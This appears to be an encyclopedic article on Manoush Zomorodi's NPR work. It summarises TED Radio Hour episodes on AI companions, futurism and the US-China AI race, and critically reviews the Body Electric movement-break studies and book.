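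Suleyman predicted that everyone will have a personal AI companion, as ordinary as a search engine or a smartphone. It will act as an assistant, a colleague, a confidant and a friend, he said. He praised Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, because "it doesn't judge you for asking a stupid question", even when you ask it for the third time. He said designers must be deliberate, since the buttons, colours and language they choose shape how people behave.

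NPR combined the two interviews in July 2025 and presented them as very different views of chatbots, but Zomorodi had recorded them separately and the guests don't debate each other. They may not disagree at all about chatbots' patience with stupid questions, since a patient tutor is useful even to someone who has no emotional attachment to it. They do disagree about Suleyman's idea of chatbots as confidants, friends and partners, because the absence of judgement he is selling worries Turkle. Suleyman has an obvious commercial interest in the matter. Microsoft also gives money to NPR, which disclosed this alongside the interview.

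### Prophets of Technology

That pairing was the second part of *Prophets of Technology*, an NPR series that ran on 11, 18 and 25 July 2025. In the introduction, the producers promised to revisit people who had predicted and shaped the digital world and to say what they had got right and wrong.

The first part featured Stewart Brand, a figure of the 1960s counterculture, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who has worked on AI for six decades and is a director of engineering at Google. NPR's *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025) credits Kurzweil with accurate predictions about portable computing. He told Zomorodi that human and computer intelligence will merge in the 2030s, so people won't know whether a thought came from their brain or a machine. He doesn't think this would devalue the human mind, because people will be proud of what they can create.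 He also expects AI to cut the time to create a medicine from years to days, and pointed to Moderna's Covid vaccine. Moderna did design the vaccine within days, but it still had to test it on people, which took most of 2020.

The guests on the third part, about biotechnology, were the neurologist Tom Oxley, the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the legal scholar Nita Farahany. Doudna, who helped discover the gene-editing tool CRISPR, said it was "entirely possible" that within 30 years doctors could edit out a person's susceptibility to Alzheimer's disease, though she didn't know whether they would. Farahany talked about headbands, watches and earbuds that monitor brain activity. She wants laws to protect "cognitive liberty", a right to control one's own brain and mental experiences, because unexpressed thoughts are among the last things companies can't yet collect.

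The series was less current than its subject required. According to NPR's round-up *AI is just the beginning. Meet the minds mapping what's next* (2025), the full interviews with Turkle, Suleyman and Farahany dated from 2024 and Doudna's from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Doudna's remarks are about gene editing and don't mention AI. The round-up doesn't mention any predictions that its guests got wrong, although checking old forecasts would have been the best reason to bring back old interviews.

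### AI episodes since late 2025

The next major AI programme, NPR's *Who is really shaping the future of AI?* (19 December 2025), turned from personal relationships to politics. It began with Alvin Wang Graylin, who has worked in the technology industry in both the United States and China. He argues that American companies exaggerate the AI race with China to win government contracts and lighter regulation. In *3 possible futures for AI* (Graylin and Zomorodi), he describes a future in which technology giants create a class of trillionaires, one in which competition leads to war and one in which humanity shares AI for the common good. To reach the third, he wants the two countries to stop the arms race and collaborate. His claim about the companies' motives is plausible, but the race could be real even if they profit from talking about it.

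NPR's John Ruwitch then compared the open-source models China prefers, which anyone can download and adapt, with the closed models of American companies. The hour ended with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks AI's rewards outweigh its risks. TED's Chris Anderson, not Zomorodi, interviewed him on stage, according to NPR's *What OpenAI's Sam Altman thinks of AI disaster scenarios* (2025).

On 3 April 2026, Zomorodi asked whether people will build AI to replace humans or enhance them. Her guests in NPR's *Could AI help us, not replace us?* (2026) were Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Apple's assistant Siri, Priya Lakhani of the education company CENTURY Tech and Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood. The episode presented "humanistic AI", the idea that AI should add to human abilities, through a test case and a discussion of the future of work. All three came from technology companies,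 and a guest whose job AI might replace would have challenged the idea more.

The show has also had guests from outside the industry. In *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers* (Geiran), the philosopher Sullivan argues that politicians and corporate leaders benefit when people feel they have no choice about AI. She says people can still vote, speak up and decide which companies get their money and data. Her argument is similar to Véliz's complaint about inevitability, but she gives more practical advice.

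Zomorodi's position on AI is milder than most of her guests'. In *Body Electric*, she writes that she is "not anti-tech" and is "cautiously hopeful" about AI, but that "tech isn't neutral" because it changes the people who use it. Turkle told her much the same, that there is "no such thing as just a tool", and so did Suleyman, who is building an AI tool. Because both guests share this view, it doesn't put her on either side of their disagreement, nor does it commit her to guests' predictions about merging minds or AI friends.

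### The show in late 2026

NPR laid off 10 people in May 2026 and offered buyouts to at least 18 more. On 9 October its new chief content officer, Nadine Zylstra, told staff that she would reorganise News, Music and Lifestyle with "no job losses", according to Lindsay (2026) in *NPR Content Chief Previews Newsroom Reorg, Assures 'No Job Losses'*. No effect on *TED Radio Hour* or its host is known. NPR is also taking on *Machine Gods*, a show about AI hosted by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who discussed it in September with Inskeep (2026) in *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI*.

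NPR lists *TED Radio Hour* as a weekly podcast with Zomorodi as host. NYU also described her as the host when it announced a public conversation with Turkle about *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle's September 2026 book on chatbots.

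## Body Electric: the series, the study and the book, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, Keith Diaz, an exercise physiologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues published a small experiment on how little people need to move to offset a day of sitting. Zomorodi read about it and asked the laboratory if she could try the routine herself. Her request led to *Body Electric*, which became an NPR series, a study of nearly 20,000 listeners and, in May 2026, a book.

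### The laboratory study

Diaz's group studied 11 people, each of whom spent five eight-hour days in the laboratory. They sat throughout one day, and on the other four they got up to walk slowly on a treadmill, for either one minute or five, and either every half hour or every hour. The researchers measured blood sugar every 15 minutes and blood pressure every hour, according to Duran, Friel and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Up Prolonged Sitting to Improve Cardiometabolic Risk*. Everyone tried all five conditions in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's walking days with their day of sitting.

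Of the four walking schedules, only five minutes every half hour significantly lowered blood sugar over the day. It also cut the spikes after large meals by 58 percent, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Rx for Prolonged Sitting*. Even a stroll can help because working muscles draw sugar out of the blood for fuel. All four schedules lowered systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. The lightest schedule, one minute an hour, lowered it the most, by 5.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for five minutes every half hour.

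Most of the schedules also improved mood and reduced fatigue, but none affected cognition. Zomorodi described the findings more generously in WAMC's *TED Radio Host Manoush Zomorodi wants your help in making "Body Electric" podcast* (2023), saying that the breaks had "incredible effects" on people's ability to concentrate, among other things. She also said the researchers had found that a morning workout didn't make up for a day of sitting, but the experiment didn't test workouts. That claim comes from older research, which Diaz read about in 2012, set out to disprove and ended up accepting.

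The blood sugar result impressed Robert Sallis, a past president of the American College of Sports Medicine, who said in Michigan Public's *Sitting all day can be deadly. 5-minute walks can offset harms* that he had never seen such a drop without medication. The size of the drop is also a reason for caution, because small studies often exaggerate large effects. *Acute Effects of Interrupting Prolonged Sitting on Glucose, Insulin and Lipid Metabolism*, a 2026 analysis that pooled experiments on healthy people, found only small short-term reductions in blood sugar. It rated the certainty of the evidence as low and concluded that the best schedule of breaks is not yet known.

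### The NPR series

Zomorodi spent one day working at a desk in Diaz's laboratory without a break. A week later she came back and walked on the treadmill every half hour. In NHPR's *'Ted Radio Hour' launches special 6-part series* (2023), she said her blood sugar was "cut nearly in half" and her blood pressure fell by five points. She told listeners that she had taken part in "that lab study", but she can't have been one of its 11 participants because she contacted the laboratory after reading the study's results.

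In the laboratory, someone tells participants when to get up and brings them lunch. Diaz worried that the routine might be useless outside it. "I can tell you what's optimal, but can anybody actually do it?" he asks in *Movement Breaks and the Body Electric Project*, an adaptation from Zomorodi's book. Zomorodi proposed that NPR make a series and invite its listeners to find out.

The six episodes ran on Tuesdays from 3 October to 7 November 2023 in the *TED Radio Hour* podcast feed. NPR's *Morning Edition* carried a weekly segment alongside them, according to Radio Online's *NPR's to Launch New Six-Part Series "Body Electric"*. The series began with how earlier kinds of work had shaped the human body, and the historian Laine Nooney then explained how the personal computer changed the way people use their bodies at work, at school and at home. Maria Liu, an optometrist who opened the first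 American clinic for controlling short-sightedness in children, discussed why more children are developing it. The neuroscientist Peter Strick described links between the core muscles and stress. According to NPR's notes, that episode also corrects a viral study's claim that smartphones were making people grow horns. Zomorodi visited a school without desks, where pupils spend a third of the day moving.

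Zomorodi gave two versions of one of the series' main statistics. She told WAMC that 85 percent of jobs are sedentary, but in the NPR launch broadcast she said that sedentary jobs had increased by nearly 85 percent since 1950, which is a different claim.

### What the listener study found

Listeners had until 8 October to sign up, and so many tried on the first day that Columbia's servers crashed. Participants first recorded their usual routine for a week. For the next two weeks they took five-minute movement breaks every 30, 60 or 120 minutes, whichever they had chosen. Most answered an emailed survey at eight each evening, but a random sample of 1,200 full-time employees instead answered five short surveys a day by text message. ThePrint's *How an NPR podcast helped prove that an hourly 'movement break'* (2026) points out that participants had no fitness trackers, reminder apps or coaches.

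The *British Journal of Sports Medicine* published the results on 23 June 2026. Of the 19,342 adults in the analysis, 11,484 (about 59 percent) took up the breaks, according to a release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. The scores below, from HealthDay (2026), show whether people found the schedule workable (feasibility), agreeable (acceptability) and a good fit (appropriateness). The researchers counted scores above 3 out of 5 as positive.

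| | Every 30 minutes | Every 60 minutes | Every 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose it | 6,108 | 9,116 | 4,118 |
| Feasibility | 3.41 | 3.80 | 4.01 |
| Acceptability | 3.91 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Appropriateness | 4.00 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Change in fatigue | −1.55 | −1.41 | −1.19 |
| Change in good mood | +1.86 | +1.65 | +1.27 |
| Change in low mood | −1.00 | −0.92 | −0.67 |

In a study this large, even a trivial change can be statistically significant, which means only that chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers therefore also compared the changes with the minimally important difference, the smallest change that people perceive as helpful or harmful. The improvements in fatigue and good mood passed that threshold for half-hourly and hourly breaks. The improvement in low mood passed it only for half-hourly breaks, though the hourly group missed it by less than a tenth of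 a point. None of the three improvements passed it for two-hourly breaks.

Participants' ratings of their own work engagement rose by 4 to 7 percent, and their ratings of their work performance rose by 1 to 3 percent. Neither change reached the threshold on any schedule. The paper concluded that breaks don't seem to disrupt work, contrary to what many people fear.

They favour hourly breaks as the best compromise. Half-hourly breaks had the largest effects but the lowest feasibility score, and people kept to them least. Two-hourly breaks were the easiest but had the smallest effects. Nearly half of the participants chose the hourly schedule unprompted.

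This reasoning leaves out blood sugar, which the listener study didn't measure. In the laboratory, walking for five minutes every hour had no significant effect on it. Somebody who follows the 2026 advice therefore has no good evidence of getting the benefit that drew so much attention to the 2023 experiment. In January 2026, Zomorodi (2026) still called half-hourly breaks "ideal" in *A walking challenge to start 2026 on your feet*, and suggested one every hour or two for people who couldn't manage that. Diaz doesn't take half-hourly breaks himself. He told her in the podcast's second season that he uses a treadmill desk and hates timers.

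### Whether more breaks bring more benefit

Zomorodi's website calls *Body Electric* one of the largest public health studies of its kind. The study's size makes the averages precise but doesn't help to explain what caused them. Like *Bored and Brilliant* in 2015, it had no comparison group. epocrates' *Hourly movement breaks lift mood, ease fatigue* (2026), a summary for doctors, concludes that the study is "not proof that hourly walks change health".

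Fatigue could have fallen for other reasons. People may have signed up when they were unusually tired and then recovered on their own, just as phone habits may have improved by themselves in the earlier project. Zomorodi also admits in the book that she "wanted so badly for this experiment to work," and participants knew what result to hope for. Before the study began, she had said on national radio that her mood was "way better" on the day she walked, and new episodes came out while people were filling in their surveys.

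Participants also chose their own schedules, which weakens the claim that more breaks bring more benefit. Those who picked half-hourly breaks may have been keener, more hopeful or freer to leave their desks, and any of these could have produced a larger improvement. Dropout could also have exaggerated the benefit of half-hourly breaks, because that schedule was the hardest to keep. If people who got nothing out of it stopped answering, the average improvement among those who remained would be higher.

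The half-hourly group also didn't move every half hour, averaging eight breaks a day according to the book. Participants sat for an average of 7.6 hours on workdays, so eight breaks is roughly one for every hour of sitting. The table therefore compares planned schedules, and the real differences between the groups were probably smaller. Even by the table's figures, four times as many planned breaks went with only a 30 percent larger drop in fatigue.

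Columbia could have avoided much of this by assigning the break schedules at random, which would have made the three groups comparable. According to Columbia's registry entry for the study, the researchers randomly assigned people to text or email surveys but let them choose how often to take breaks. The main aim was to learn what people would do in ordinary life, and some volunteers would have refused a schedule they hadn't picked. Letting them choose was reasonable for measuring feasibility, but it badly weakened the comparison of effects.

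The paper acknowledges that all the outcomes were subjective, that two weeks is short and that participants were mostly white, female and highly educated. It still concludes that movement breaks are "implementable and effective", and that the findings can be added to existing guidelines and used as a basis for future trials. "Implementable" is fair for people like these volunteers. Nearly 85 percent were women, and three-quarters of those with jobs worked from home at least part of the time, where nobody would object to them walking around. WAMC's interviewer had raised the case of a bus driver, who can't stand up every half hour, and the study offers little help to workers in that position.

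"Effective" is harder to defend on these data alone. The laboratory study helps, because its participants felt better on most of their walking schedules than on their day of sitting. Breaks therefore probably improve mood and fatigue somewhat. It is still unclear whether half-hourly breaks do so more than hourly ones, and a randomised trial should come before any guideline that specifies how often to take them.

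### Earlier versions of the results

NPR had broadcast preliminary results in November 2023, more than two years before the paper. In a transcript from the Virginia broadcaster VPM, Diaz said that fatigue had improved by about 30 percent with breaks every half hour, 25 percent with breaks every hour and 20 percent with breaks every two hours. Zomorodi said on air that no other scientists had reviewed the figures. The book gives a range of 21 to 28 percent, so more frequent breaks still went with larger improvements, but the gap between the groups was slightly smaller.

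The book also describes the drop in fatigue as the difference between days when people kept moving and days when they didn't. But a day packed with meetings leaves people tired and also stops them taking breaks, so the tiredness may come from the meetings.

The published paper is more cautious about work performance than Zomorodi is. The book reports gains of about 4 percent in the quantity and quality of work and says performance "improved". In her January 2026 challenge, she wrote that listeners had reported "higher productivity". The paper's figure for performance is 1 to 3 percent, which is too small for participants to notice by the authors' standard.

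The number of participants depends on the stage of the study:

- About 23,000 people signed up, according to the November 2023 broadcast.
- 20,217 enrolled, according to the registry. Applicants had to be adults who spoke English, had a smartphone and had no injury or heart symptoms that would make walking risky. This is the book's "over 20,000".
- 19,342 were in the published analysis. The other 875 may have been participants abroad, since the book mentions sign-ups from 74 other countries and epocrates describes the 19,342 as US adults.
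- 11,484 took up the breaks.

Columbia had planned to recruit 50,000. The last figure on the list is the least clear. The book says that 60 percent "completed the study requirements", but HealthDay says that 59.4 percent "initiated" the breaks. If HealthDay is right, fewer than 60 percent finished. The book also says that 82 percent enjoyed the experience, but this figure covers only those who completed the study, and people who disliked it had good reason to leave early.

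Zomorodi calls the project a "massive clinical trial". The term is defensible because the registry lists the project as an interventional study, in which researchers ask people to do something and record what happens. But many readers will assume that a clinical trial has randomly assigned treatments and a comparison group. BMJ Group's release labels the evidence "observational".

Individual stories encouraged listeners to expect larger benefits than the average results support. In the November broadcast, Zomorodi described a woman in Dallas who had had a stroke the year before. Her blood pressure fell by 40 points over the project, and her doctor thought she might soon come off insulin. The laboratory breaks had lowered blood pressure by only four or five points, so something else probably explains most of her drop.

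The early reports were more useful on what stopped people taking breaks. In *Sitting down all day is killing us*, published in the *Los Angeles Times*, Zomorodi and Diaz (2023) wrote that only half of participants could manage half-hourly breaks, compared with 70 to 80 percent for the less frequent ones. Participants blamed pressure to be productive, being too busy and workplace norms. Zomorodi and Diaz argued that employers and schools would have to make room for movement, much as offices once accommodated smoking breaks. This conclusion doesn't depend on a comparison group, because people can usually say what kept them at their desks.

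### The book

In 2025, Zomorodi was a resident at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy, which hosts scholars, artists and others whose work the foundation considers of public benefit. Flatiron Books published *Body Electric* on 5 May 2026, seven weeks before the journal article appeared.

The first of its three parts explains how people came to sit so much and sets out the programme of movement breaks. The second covers the eyes, lungs, posture and nervous system and suggests a small daily change for each. The third applies the ideas to different generations, from children growing up online to older people who want to stay active.

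Zomorodi's website sums up the argument as "why small changes matter more than digital detoxes". She writes in the introduction that most people can't go off the grid and don't want to, and she describes her own smartphone as a lifeline. In the listener study, people found a schedule more feasible the less it required of them, which supports part of her argument. But the study didn't include a detox, so it can't show which approach does more good.

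She suggests that beginners start with one minute of movement every two hours, which is less than anything Diaz's group tested. The lightest schedule was one minute every hour in the laboratory and five minutes every two hours for listeners. She also says "the science supports all of it", referring to full-on, gradual and day-by-day approaches. Her suggestion is a sensible way to start a habit, but neither study shows that one minute every two hours improves anyone's health.

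The book also looks at whole communities, such as Albert Lea, Minnesota, which redesigned its infrastructure in 2009 to encourage walking. Some 1,100 residents joined walking groups, and 60 percent of them were still active five years later, according to the passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews (2026). The city reported a 40 percent cut in healthcare costs for its workers. The walking groups are the more convincing part, because five years is far longer than the two-week listener study. Costs can fall for many reasons, and the passage doesn't compare Albert Lea with a similar town.

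Kirkus called the book an "upbeat, lively volume" and a "commonsense guide". It also repeated, without comment, Zomorodi's finding that half-hourly breaks "significantly" lower blood pressure and blood sugar even in a healthy person. That finding came from two days of her own readings. Publishers Weekly was less enthusiastic, describing the book as "competent if familiar" and its message as one most readers would already know, but it praised the practical instructions and the "lucid explanations" of how modern life harms eyesight, hearing, posture and attention.
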